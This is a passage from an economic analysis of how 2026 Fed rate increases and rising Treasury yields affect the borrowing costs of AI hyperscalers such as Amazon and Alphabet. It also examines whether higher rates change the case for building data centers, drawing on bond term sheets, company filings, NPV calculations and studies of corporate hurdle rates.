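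A second increase on December 9, to between 4 and 4.25 percent, looks close to certain. All 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected it, and 52 of them expected at least one more afterwards, mostly by the end of March, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026). Traders had fully priced it in by December 1, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates after a December 4 report showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when a gain of 92,000 had been forecast. The ten-year yield slipped only to 5.04 percent that morning, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), which also reported the analysts' expectations and the jobs figures.

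That leaves the new projections and Warsh's press conference as the likelier sources of surprise. Brooks expects the median projection for the end of 2027 to rise by a quarter point and thinks a rise of anything near half a point would unsettle investors. This is one economist's forecast. Brooks also opposes the rate increases and admits misjudging how tough the Fed would sound in September.

### What pushed the ten-year yield up

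Most of the summer's rise in longer-term yields came from real yields, meaning yields after expected inflation is subtracted. The July minutes attribute the whole increase since June to real yields, and Fed staff attributed most of the increase from July to September to them as well. Yields rose by roughly 60 to 65 basis points over the two periods together. If real yields made up all of the first increase and more than half of the second, inflation compensation accounts for less than a third of the total.

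Early December prices fit this pattern. Ten-year Treasuries with inflation protection yielded 2.93 percent on December 3. Subtracting that from the 5.07 percent yield on ordinary ten-year Treasuries leaves inflation compensation of about 2.1 percent a year, close to the Fed's goal. A hyperscaler selling bonds at these yields therefore pays a high rate even after inflation, which makes it harder to argue that inflation will greatly reduce the real burden of the debt.

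Expected Fed policy and the term premium both contributed to the rise in real yields, but the published evidence on how much each contributed is mostly qualitative. The manager of the Fed's market operations told the September meeting that part of the rise in yields reflected strong economic data and a higher expected path for the Fed's rate. The manager also relayed market commentary that attributed higher term premiums to geopolitics, heavy borrowing for AI and the buybacks. Karoui had attributed the earlier rise, in the spring, mainly to expected Fed policy.

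How much of the ten-year yield's rise between late July and early December came from expected Fed policy depends on how long investors expected higher rates to last. In late July, traders were pricing in a target range of 4 to 4.25 percent by the end of March 2027. By early December, they were pricing in 4.5 to 4.75 percent by the end of 2027, half a point higher. The ten-year yield was probably near 4.7 percent in late July, so it rose by about 0.35 points over the same months. By a rough calculation, the higher path would explain all of that rise if investors expected the extra half point to last about seven years, but only 0.15 points, a little under half, if they expected it to last three.

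Market prices also overstate how far investors expect rates to rise if those prices include a premium for risk. In July, the median respondent to the Fed's survey of market participants expected no change in rates through 2027 and then a cut, while prices implied two increases by March. Brooks thinks that a good part of the two increases priced in for 2027 is a risk premium. If so, expected policy would account for less of the rise and the term premium for more. But the Fed raised its rate in September, so market prices over the summer were a better guide than the survey.

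In September Warsh named three causes of higher yields: a stronger economy, the war in Iran and its effect on energy prices, and competition for capital from hyperscalers. Yardeni thinks the rise mostly reflected growth. Roytburg pointed out that Warsh had left out the federal deficit, which most bond investors consider the main cause. A stronger economy would raise yields mainly through expected policy, since the Fed would keep its rate higher for longer. Deficits would raise them mainly through the term premium, because investors have more bonds to absorb.

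How much the Fed could help a company with bonds to sell depends on whether expected policy or the term premium caused the rise in long-term rates. If it was expected policy, a few softer remarks from Warsh could undo a lot of the rise. If it was the term premium, the Fed could lower its own rate and still leave ten- and thirty-year borrowing expensive. A cut might even make that borrowing more expensive if investors decided that the Fed had given up on controlling inflation.

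### What the gap between two- and ten-year yields means

The gap between ten- and two-year yields shrank from 0.74 percentage points in February to 0.29 in June. Ehsan drew a conclusion about technology companies from this, describing it as "the bond market quietly questioning the growth story". If that were right, bond prices would reflect investors' doubts about the return on AI spending.

The gap between the two yields can narrow because the ten-year yield falls or because the two-year yield rises faster than the ten-year. Doubts about growth would normally pull the ten-year yield down, since a weaker economy means lower overnight rates for years to come. But in June the ten-year yield was high, in the 94th percentile of its range over the previous 12 months, according to Ehsan's own column. Torres attributed the narrow gap to the jump in the two-year yield.

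Expected Fed increases can produce that jump without any change in how investors see technology. The two-year yield depends on the overnight rate over only the next 24 months. Suppose investors start to expect that rate to be half a point higher for two years and then return to its old path. The two-year yield rises by 0.5 points and the ten-year yield by 0.1, so the gap between them narrows by 0.4 points, nearly as much as the 0.45 points it narrowed between February and June.

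October 15 is a better example of how doubt about AI can affect Treasury yields. That week, bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. On the 15th, the ten-year yield fell 9 basis points and the two-year yield fell slightly, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Yardeni attributed the drop to investors beginning to worry about whether the AI boom could last and what a slowdown would do to the economy. One day's trading can't prove that, but the fall in the ten-year yield is consistent with it.

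Part of Ehsan's reading still holds. If investors expect the Fed to undo its increases after a couple of years, they may think that higher rates will slow the economy. But that would be a view about the whole economy, hardly specific to technology companies. By December 3 the gap between the two-year and ten-year yields had narrowed to 0.21 points, even though the ten-year yield was more than half a point above its June level, so the narrowing again came mostly from a rise in the two-year yield.

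### Amazon's bonds at 2025 and 2026 yields

Amazon's bond sale of November 17, 2025 is a useful test case because it came before yields rose. Amazon sold six bonds, called tranches, with terms from three to 40 years. According to the term sheet published by FinancialReports (2025), the three-year tranche yielded 3.908 percent, a spread of 30 basis points over Treasuries. The Treasury yield was therefore 3.608 percent, or 92 percent of Amazon's yield. The five-year tranche yielded 4.124 percent, made up of a 3.724 percent Treasury yield and a spread of 40 basis points. Amazon set the coupons slightly lower, at 3.9 and 4.1 percent, so investors paid slightly less than face value.

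The table compares each tranche with the US government's borrowing cost on December 3, 2026. The three-, five- and seven-year Treasury yields are estimated from a straight line between the two- and ten-year yields. The 40-year tranche is compared with the 30-year Treasury.

| Amazon tranche | Coupon | Amazon's yield, November 2025 | Treasury yield, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, due 2028 | 3.900% | 3.908% | about 4.9% |
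| 5 years, due 2030 | 4.100% | 4.124% | about 4.9% |
| 7 years, due 2033 | 4.350% | 4.375% | about 5.0% |
| 10 years, due 2035 | 4.650% | 4.681% | 5.07% |
| 30 years, due 2055 | 5.450% | 5.483% | 5.42% |
| 40 years, due 2065 | 5.550% | 5.583% | 5.42% |

By December 2026 the US government was paying more to borrow for ten years than Amazon had paid a year earlier. At the same 30-basis-point spread over Treasuries, a new three-year Amazon bond would yield about 5.2 percent, up 1.3 points, entirely because Treasury yields had risen.

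The Fed's target range was 3.75 to 4 percent on both dates, because the September increase reversed the cut of December 2025. But investors' expectations of the Fed's next moves had changed. In November 2025 the three-year Treasury yielded less than the bottom of the range, which suggests that investors expected cuts. A year later they expected increases, and the shorter tranches, which depend most on the Fed's next few decisions, show the largest difference.

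At the longest maturities, Treasury yields matter just as much, but the spread is larger. At the spread Meta paid in October 2025, a new thirty-year bond would have yielded 6.40 percent on December 3, about half a percentage point more than in June. The actual cost was probably higher, since the Fed's September minutes describe spreads on hyperscaler debt as still wide.

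## What higher rates add to the interest bill

Higher rates raise the cost of new borrowing and floating-rate loans but not of existing fixed-rate debt, so the effect on a company's interest bill depends on how much of each it has.

### Which debt gets more expensive, and when

When the Fed raises rates, interest on floating-rate debt rises first. Lenders usually set that interest at a fixed margin over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the going rate for overnight loans backed by Treasuries, which moves closely with the Fed's rate. Alphabet had very little floating-rate debt in June. Its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026), lists $500 million of notes whose rates reset every quarter and $1.3 billion drawn from credit lines, out of about $101 billion of long-term debt. A quarter-point Fed increase would add about $4.5 million a year to Alphabet's interest bill, while its roughly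 $73 billion of cash and debt securities due within a year could earn about $180 million more.

Other companies are somewhat more exposed. Amazon reported borrowing $15.4 billion of short-term debt in the first half of 2026 and repaying $15.7 billion. It pays the current rate each time it renews such loans. Microsoft's bond sale in late October included some floating-rate notes, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026).

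Most hyperscaler bonds have fixed coupons, so the interest owed on them doesn't change when market yields rise. Amazon, for example, still pays 1.5 percent on a bond due in June 2030, or $15 million a year for every $1 billion it borrowed, although the bond yielded about 4.40 percent in May 2026. FXStreet's *How long can AI ignore yields?* took that yield to mean that technology companies' borrowing costs were rising, which was true of the next bond Amazon sold.

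Amazon will face the higher cost in 2030 if it sells a new bond to repay the old one. At 4.40 percent, annual interest on each $1 billion would rise from $15 million to $44 million. At December's yields, it would be at least $52 million. Nobody knows what rates will be in 2030, so these numbers only show how cheap the old debt is.

Little of this cheap debt matures soon. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) lists four bonds from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, totaling $9.5 billion, that fall due in the first half of 2027. Their coupons range from 1.2 to 3.3 percent, and they cost the three companies about $276 million a year in interest. Replacing them at 6 percent would raise that to about $570 million a year, an increase of roughly $300 million. Another $5.75 billion in bonds falls due later in 2027.

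Refinancing matters less for Alphabet than it would for a company that had borrowed heavily when rates were low. Only $11 billion of the debt Alphabet held in June was borrowed before 2025. The rest was recent enough that its rates were already close to current ones.

### The extra cost of bonds sold in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold $229 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Brill. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.6 percentage points between June and mid-October. As a simple upper estimate, if all those bonds paid 0.6 points more, the companies would owe an extra $1.4 billion a year, or less than 0.2 percent of $750 billion of capex.

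That overstates the effect on those bonds, because the companies sold many of them before yields rose. Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of the year, about 80 percent of it by the end of March. About $71 billion of the $229 billion is also in other currencies, so US Treasury yields affect it less.

The $229 billion is too low, however. Brill wrote that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, but *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported in late October that the company was preparing its first US investment-grade bond in more than nine years. According to Moltzen, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, and Alphabet borrowed C$6 billion two weeks later. Brill's list appears to omit all of this debt. Adding it brings the five companies' total for the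 year to about $300 billion, which matches the June forecast and equals 40 percent of capex instead of 31 percent. The extra interest at 0.6 points rises to $1.8 billion, still only about a quarter of 1 percent of capex.

Even if the hyperscalers paid a full percentage point more on all the debt they have added since the end of 2024, which Brill puts at $365 billion, the extra interest would be $3.65 billion a year. That is about 1 percent of the $323 billion by which their annual EBITDA grew over the same period. At a rate of 5.5 percent, all the interest on the added debt would be about $20 billion a year, or 6 percent of that growth.

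EBITDA makes the interest burden look lighter, though, because it excludes depreciation on servers, one of the largest costs of the AI build-out. Operating income is profit after that cost. One extra percentage point of interest on all of Amazon's $128.9 billion of long-term debt would add about $1.3 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of its operating income for the year to June.

### What the companies' accounts show

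Amazon and Alphabet sold more than three quarters of the bonds on Brill's list, so any effect of higher rates should be easiest to see in their accounts. The usual measure is interest coverage, which is operating income divided by interest expense. A coverage of 20 means that a company's operating income is 20 times its interest expense.

| April–June 2026 | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Interest expense | $1,314m | $1,278m |
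| Interest expense a year earlier | $516m | $261m |
| Interest income | $1,295m | $1,430m |
| Operating income | $27.5bn | $40.6bn (July–September) |
| Interest coverage | about 21 times | about 32 times |

Alphabet's interest coverage is approximate because it compares second-quarter interest with third-quarter operating income. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) is the source for the operating income. Alphabet sold another $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter. At 5 percent, a full quarter's interest on them would reduce coverage to about 25 times.

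Interest expense has risen fast at both companies, mostly because they owe more. Amazon's quarterly interest expense grew by $798 million in a year, and its long-term debt rose by $63 billion in the first half of 2026. If higher rates had added 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate on all that new debt, they would account for $95 million of the quarterly increase, or about an eighth. The true share is probably smaller, since Amazon did most of the borrowing before April.

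Interest income still roughly covers interest expense at Alphabet and Amazon, but the surplus that once let them benefit from higher rates has nearly gone. In the second quarter of 2025, Alphabet received $789 million more in interest than it paid, and Amazon received $569 million more. A year later, Alphabet's surplus had shrunk to $152 million and Amazon had a deficit of $19 million.

Coupons on new bonds show roughly what borrowing costs the other three. At 6 percent, Microsoft's $25 billion would cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest, while the company paid its shareholders $10.2 billion in a single quarter. Meta agreed to pay 7.35 percent on notes due in 2046, according to Moltzen. At that rate, interest on $25 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, compared with operating cash flow of $32.8 billion in the third quarter. Oracle pays 8.65 percent on notes due the same year, and Microsoft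 pays 6.15 percent. The 2.5-point gap is about four times the summer's rise in the ten-year Treasury yield, so lenders' opinion of Oracle matters more to the company than the Fed does.

### Interest that appears later, or as rent

Reported interest expense leaves out some of the interest that companies pay. When a company borrows to build a data center, accounting rules require it to add the interest during construction to the cost of the building. This capitalized interest reduces profit only after the building opens, as part of yearly depreciation. If a company capitalizes $60 million of interest on equipment that it depreciates over six years, profit falls by $10 million a year, even though the company has already paid the interest.

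Alphabet capitalized $363 million of interest in the second quarter, up from $92 million a year earlier. Adding it back raises the quarter's interest to $1.64 billion and cuts interest coverage from 32 times to about 25. Alphabet will capitalize more interest, because assets that it had bought or was building but had not yet put into service grew from $78.6 billion to $122.8 billion in six months.

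Companies pay a larger amount of interest indirectly through leases, because part of the rent covers the landlord's interest. Moody's (2026), the credit rating agency, therefore counts leases as debt and includes rent payments in interest expense. Amazon paid $3.5 billion for operating leases in the second quarter, some of it presumably for warehouses. Treating all of that rent as interest would reduce Amazon's interest coverage from 21 to about 6.

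Moody's also found that, by the end of 2025, the hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future lease payments, including $662 billion on leases that had not started. Landlords who borrow at higher rates will want more rent on new leases, so the hyperscalers will pay some of the cost of higher rates as rent rather than interest.

The companies can generally deduct interest from taxable profit. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, an extra $1.4 billion of interest therefore costs about $1.1 billion after tax. A company needs taxable profits to benefit, and these companies mostly have them.

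### How the companies limit their exposure

The simplest protection is to borrow before rates rise. Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in the first quarter of 2026, with an average coupon of 4.80 percent and an average life of 15 years. Microsoft waited until the autumn. It has the highest possible credit rating, AAA, but pays more on its 2046 notes than Alphabet pays on any of those first-quarter bonds, even the longest, which matures in 2066. Wider credit spreads probably explain part of the difference.

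Borrowing early also costs money. If Alphabet kept $1 billion of that money in short-term investments earning 3.65 percent, it would lose about $11.5 million a year until it spent the cash. Microsoft had enough cash to avoid that cost for longer. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was ready to raise more money when market conditions were favorable.

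Long maturities postpone refinancing. Microsoft planned to split its bond sale into ten parts with maturities from two to 40 years, and one of Alphabet's sterling bonds runs until 2126. The borrower usually pays a higher yield on longer bonds, and it may still owe the money long after it has scrapped the servers it funded.

A company that plans to sell bonds in a few months can use a Treasury lock, a contract that fixes today's Treasury yield for the future sale. If the ten-year yield rises by half a point before the company sells $1 billion of bonds, its interest rises by $5 million a year, and the lock pays roughly enough to make up for it. If yields fall, the company owes money on the lock, which roughly offsets the savings from cheaper borrowing. The lock does not protect against a rise in the credit spread.

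Alphabet says in its filing that it may hedge interest rates in roughly this way, but it transferred only $1 million of gains to its profit figures in the second quarter. Companies often spread such gains over the life of a bond, but even allowing for that, this kind of hedging has hardly affected Alphabet's interest bill so far.

Swaps can fix the payments on a floating-rate loan, but they can also increase a company's exposure to rising rates. A company with a fixed-rate bond can use a swap to receive fixed payments and pay a floating rate. It might do this if it expects rates to fall, or if it holds a lot of cash whose return also moves with short-term rates. On $1 billion swapped this way, every quarter-point Fed increase raises annual interest costs by $2.5 million within months, even though the bond's coupon stays the same.

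### Borrowing in other currencies

Alphabet raised more in foreign currencies than in dollars in the first half of 2026, $31.8 billion compared with $20 billion. By July the other hyperscalers were heading for Europe's bond markets as well, according to Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*. The coupons in Alphabet's filing show part of the attraction:

| Currency | Amount | Average coupon | Average maturity |
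|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0bn | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5bn | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Canadian dollar | C$8.5bn | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Euro | €9.0bn | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Japanese yen | ¥576.5bn | 2.65% | 8 years |
| Swiss franc | CHF3.1bn | 1.06% | 10 years |

Alphabet's Swiss franc bonds carry low interest rates, but the company has to repay them in francs. If it converted the money into dollars to buy servers and the franc then rose by nearly 4 percent a year against the dollar, the saving would disappear. Alphabet could fix the exchange rate in advance, but the cost of doing so reflects the gap between Swiss and US interest rates and would cancel most of the saving.

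Income in the same currency as the debt is better protection. If Alphabet earns francs in Switzerland, it can use them to pay interest on franc debt, whatever the exchange rate. In June it was using $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt, about half the total, to offset currency risk on its foreign subsidiaries.

Borrowing abroad makes Alphabet less dependent on the Fed and more dependent on other central banks, several of which were also raising rates in 2026. It also gives the company more buyers for its bonds, which may matter more than the interest rate it pays, given how much debt it has to sell.

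### What several more years of borrowing would add

Interest costs will keep growing even if rates stop rising. If the hyperscalers sell $300 billion of bonds in each of 2027 and 2028 and use little of the money to repay old debt, they will have added about $1 trillion of debt since 2024. At 6 percent, interest on that debt would be about $60 billion a year. If operating cash flow grew 30 percent a year from $790 billion, it would be about $1.3 trillion in 2028, and interest would equal between 4 and 5 percent of it. At 20 percent growth, interest would equal a little over 5 percent.

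If rates were one percentage point higher during those two years, the new bonds would cost an extra $6 billion a year in interest. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could easily afford their shares, while Oracle, with the highest coupons and the smallest business, would find it hardest. The extra cost would also outlast the high rates, because a company that sells a thirty-year bond in 2028 pays the same coupon until 2058 unless it buys the bond back.

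## How interest rates change whether a data center is worth building

Higher rates add to the interest bill. They also raise the return that a data center has to earn, even if the company pays for it in cash.

### What a project has to earn

The standard test is net present value. The company estimates how much cash the data center will bring in each year after running costs. It then works out what each year's cash is worth today, given the return it requires, adds up those amounts, and subtracts the cost of building. If the result is above zero, the project earns more than the required return.

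Suppose a company can buy $100 of chips that will bring in $25.40 a year for five years. At a required return of 8 percent, that income is worth $101.41 today, so the net present value is $1.41. At 9 percent, the income is worth $98.80, and the net present value is minus $1.20. The company should buy the chips at 8 percent but not at 9 percent.

Turning the calculation around gives the yearly income that a project needs to break even:

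payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the asset lasts. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. For $100 of chips that last five years, the annual payment at 8 percent is $25.05. In the first year, $8 of that is the return on the $100, and the other $17.05 recovers part of the purchase price.

The r in the formula is the whole cost of capital, not just the interest rate on debt. Suppose a company gets 10 percent of its funding from lenders at 6 percent interest and the rest from shareholders who require a 9 percent return. Ignoring tax, its cost of capital is 8.7 percent. If Treasury yields rise by one percentage point and investors want the same extra return for risk as before, r also rises by one point. If only the company's credit spread widens by one point, r rises by 0.1 points.

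Analysts apply the same reasoning to projects that companies pay for in cash. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100-megawatt data center that a hyperscaler builds with its own money. The paper still requires the data center to earn about 6 percent a year after inflation. With inflation of around 2 percent, that is roughly 8 percent, which is a reasonable starting point for an example.

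### Chips and buildings

The effect of a higher r depends heavily on how long the asset lasts. The table shows the yearly income needed for each $100 spent.

| What the $100 buys | Needed at 8% | Needed at 9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last 5 years | $25.05 | $25.71 | 2.6% |
| A building that lasts 30 years | $8.88 | $9.73 | 9.6% |
| $60 of those chips and $40 of that building | $18.58 | $19.32 | 4.0% |

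At 8 percent, each $100 spent on chips has to bring in $125 over their life, including $25 of return. Each $100 spent on the building has to bring in $266, including $166 of return. A higher rate raises only the return, so it adds much more to the amount the building has to bring in. The mixed example assumes the company can replace worn-out chips at the same price.

*How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, described high rates depressing housing and other construction while data center spending surged. Asset lifetimes may help explain this, because houses last for decades, while most of the money in a data center goes into equipment that lasts a few years. But demand for AI computing has also grown much faster than demand for houses, so asset lifetimes are at most part of the explanation.

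Estimates of computing equipment's share of a data center's cost range from 50 to 80 percent. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for the building and power supply. Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts equipment at about 80 percent. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, put the building and its electrical systems at 30 to 50 percent, which leaves 50 to 70 percent for equipment. Across the full range of estimates, raising r from 8 to 9 percent adds between 3.2 and 4.5 percent to the income a project needs.

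The income needed from Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus would rise from about $8.2 billion a year to $8.5 billion, before running costs. A company that expects a healthy profit from the campus would still build it despite the extra $300 million a year.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because 30 years is a long life for everything outside the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 15 years for the building, power and cooling equipment, and four for the chips. With those lifetimes and 70 percent of the money going into chips, raising the cost of capital by one percentage point adds only 2.8 percent. A quarter-point Fed increase would add less than 1 percent, even if it raised the cost of capital by the full quarter point.

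### How long the chips last

If the chips in the mixed example last three years instead of five, the amount the project needs each year at an 8 percent cost of capital rises 44 percent, from $18.58 to $26.84. That is about eleven times the effect of the extra percentage point. The cost of capital would have to rise from 8 percent to about 18.5 percent to have the same effect. Shortening the chips' life by three and a half months has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the cost of capital.

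The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result with a more detailed model, which also covers electricity, maintenance and staff. In that model, a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Nobody yet knows how long the chips will stay useful. Epoch AI based its assumed lifetime partly on the ones hyperscalers use in their accounts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace chips every four years, but they call this controversial and also give a range of three to six years. A company can report higher profits by assuming a longer life in its accounts, but that doesn't extend the chips' useful life.

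A chip can also keep working long after it has stopped bringing in much revenue. At mid-2026 prices, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, that would be about $58 a year for every $100 of cost. But as better chips came out, monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions before the operator replaced the old chips. At $50 million a month, the data center would bring in only about $15 a year per $100 of cost. Even before subtracting running costs, that is less than the $18.58 a year it needs on average.

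Income that arrives early makes a project less sensitive to interest rates, because the company waits less time for it. It also makes a mistake about the first two or three years very costly. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, said in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two years, which may push down the price of older ones faster. In an earlier draft of the Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh compared lending against AI chips with lending against aircraft, and warned that the chips have a shorter economic life and could easily become obsolete.

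Demand matters as much as chip life. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue raises the value of a data center by about 8.5 percent. A manager who is unsure whether chips will last three years or six, or what customers will pay for them in 2029, has little reason to spend much time on a quarter-point change in r.

### Delays, taxes and signed contracts

A construction delay makes a project more sensitive to rates because the company has to wait longer for its money. Suppose the company pays for the building two years before opening and buys the chips just before opening. The mixed project then needs $19.17 a year at 8 percent and $20.05 at 9 percent, an increase of 4.6 percent, compared with 4.0 percent without the delay. In practice companies pay for construction in stages, so the real effect is smaller.

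If the power connection arrives a year late and the chips sit in a warehouse, the project needs $20.71 at 8 percent and $21.86 at 9 percent, so the extra point adds 5.6 percent. At the 8 percent rate, the delay alone adds 8 percent, more than the extra point did in the original example, and the chips lose a year of useful life.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a one-year delay would cost their 100-megawatt data center $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the electricity price would cost it less, $441 million. They report that US projects take about two years from approval to first operation and assume another year to reach full capacity, so a company building now has to guess what computing power will sell for in 2029.

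That $10 billion includes an estimate of what the site will be worth after twelve years of operation. Raising the required return from 6 to 7 percent after inflation would reduce that part of the value by more than a tenth. So the total value of a very profitable data center can be quite sensitive to rates, even though its owner would build it at either rate.

Tax rules make the investment a little less sensitive to interest rates. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US law passed in 2025, permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year they buy it. At a tax rate of 21 percent, if a company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, $100 of chips would need to bring in $26.39 a year at 8 percent interest and $27.23 at 9 percent. With the immediate deduction, those figures go back to $25.05 and $25.71, so the extra percentage point raises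 the required income by 2.6 percent instead of 3.2 percent. The immediate deduction has this effect because the government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost up front and later takes 21 percent of the income.

A company needs enough taxable profit to use the immediate write-off, and even then the benefit is modest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that losing it would cost the data center they analyzed $61 million, probably in part because ordinary tax schedules already let companies deduct equipment costs fairly quickly.

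Contracts that customers sign in advance can matter more. By July 2026, the hyperscalers had $2.1 trillion in contracts for services they had yet to deliver, up 184 percent in a year, according to a report by the bank Jefferies that the Indian news agency ANI covered in *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026). A signed contract makes it less likely that revenue will arrive late or not at all, so investors may accept a lower return.

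*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that nearly all of CoreWeave's existing debt cost about 7 percent because its signed customers mostly had top credit ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15 to 16 percent. If those rates were the whole cost of capital, $100 of chips that last five years would need to earn $24.39 a year to break even at 7 percent and $29.83 at 15 percent.

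A contract with a customer protects a company from higher rates only if the company also fixes the cost of its funding. If it agrees on a price when its cost of capital is 8 percent and later raises the money at 9 percent, it can't charge the customer more. The protection also depends on the customer being able to pay, and some of the largest buyers of AI computing are young companies that rely on investors.

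### How companies respond to changes in rates

*Do CFOs Think Investment is Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2013) uses a survey of chief financial officers by Duke University and CFO Magazine to examine whether companies would do what the formula implies they should. In September 2012, 517 finance chiefs at US nonfinancial companies said how far borrowing costs would have to fall before they started or expanded projects, and how far those costs would have to rise before they delayed or stopped any. They were told to assume that demand and other costs stayed the same.

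About 68 percent of the finance chiefs said that no fall in rates would change their plans. They were somewhat more sensitive to increases, but only 16 percent would cut back after a rise of one percentage point or less, and 58 percent would stick to their plans even after a rise of three points. Sharpe and Suarez found that, among those who would not respond to falling rates, 32 percent cited plenty of cash or little need for debt, the most common explanation. Another 27 percent said that rates were already very low or that their projects earned far more than the interest rate.

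Companies that planned to borrow were more sensitive to rate increases, and 19 percent of them would cut back after a rise of one percentage point or less, compared with 12 percent of companies with no plans to borrow. Companies that expected rapid growth were less sensitive, although the published table lists only 14 firms in the fastest-growing group. Hyperscalers now borrow heavily and are also growing fast. In 2012 they would have had the spare cash that many finance chiefs mentioned, but most no longer do.

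The survey is also a weak guide to the hyperscalers because a third of the companies had less than $25 million in annual revenue, and the finance chiefs were answering a hypothetical question when rates were unusually low. Sharpe and Suarez pointed out that total investment could still fall a lot if the few rate-sensitive companies made large cuts.

They found a likely reason for the answers in companies' hurdle rates, which had stayed near 15 percent on average for decades while the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 10 percent to 2 percent. At a 15 percent hurdle rate, the mixed data center has to earn $23.99 a year per $100, compared with $18.58 at 8 percent. A project that meets the 15 percent rate would still be profitable if the cost of capital rose by several points. A later version of the study, *Why isn't Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2014),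 also found that companies expecting faster growth tended to set higher hurdle rates.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, avoided the problem of hypothetical questions by studying what companies had told analysts. They and a team of assistants read transcripts of conference calls and recorded about 7,000 statements by 3,000 companies in 20 countries, going back to 2001. Some statements gave the company's hurdle rate and others its estimate of its cost of capital.

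Changes in the cost of capital had almost no effect on hurdle rates within two years. Most companies changed their hurdle rate less than once every five years. Because most updated their estimate of the cost of capital every year, Gormsen and Huber concluded that they were keeping the hurdle rate steady on purpose. A large company may benefit more from clear, stable investment rules than from a precise hurdle rate.

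The evidence is less clear on how far hurdle rates eventually adjust. Gormsen and Huber write that the adjustment is nearly complete after more than five years, but the chart with their article shows hurdle rates moving only about 0.6 points for each point of change in the cost of capital, even after twelve years or more. The average across all periods was 0.25 points.

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.6 percentage points between June and October. If a hyperscaler's cost of capital rose as much and it raised its hurdle rate by the same amount, the mixed project would need to earn about 2.4 percent more. If it raised its hurdle rate by only a quarter of that amount, which is the average response, the project would need to earn about 0.6 percent more. The hurdle rate would probably rise even less over the first year or two.

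Gormsen and Huber found that companies invested less in the year after they raised their hurdle rates. Prologis, which owns and develops warehouses, told investors that it reviews its cost of capital every four to six weeks, according to Capital Gains' *Hurdle Rates*. Its assets last for decades, so it has more reason to track that cost. The developers that build data centers and lease them to hyperscalers are in a similar position. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in an earlier draft that debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the building and power supply, while the hyperscalers themselves mostly pay for the chips.

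A third study seems to point the other way. Ottonello and Winberry (2020), in *Financial Heterogeneity and the Investment Channel of Monetary Policy*, found that companies with little debt and low default risk changed their investment the most after unexpected moves in monetary policy. That would suggest Alphabet and Microsoft should react more than Oracle.

Their explanation is that borrowing more raises a risky company's interest rate more than a safe company's. A safe company can borrow another $10 billion at nearly the same rate, so it can expand a lot when rates fall. A risky company pays a higher spread on each additional loan, which soon cancels the benefit of the lower rate. For the same reason, the safe company cuts back more when rates rise.

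The survey and the monetary policy study don't necessarily conflict. Ottonello and Winberry compared companies with each other, so even the companies that reacted most may not have reacted much. They also measured actual investment, while the survey asked finance chiefs what they expected to do. If both are right, heavy borrowing could make a hyperscaler less sensitive to the Fed and more dependent on how much lenders trust it.

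The economist Menzie Chinn expects AI spending to depend more on market interest rates as companies borrow to fund it. In *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, a July 2026 post on Econbrowser, Chinn argued that companies treat their own cash as cheaper than borrowed money and pay less attention to bond yields while they have plenty of cash. Once they need outside funding, their hurdle rate (the minimum return they require from a project) follows yields more closely. This departs from the textbook rule that a project should meet the same hurdle rate whether it is funded with cash or debt, but it matches the survey answers of companies that planned to borrow.

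### Building to keep up with rivals

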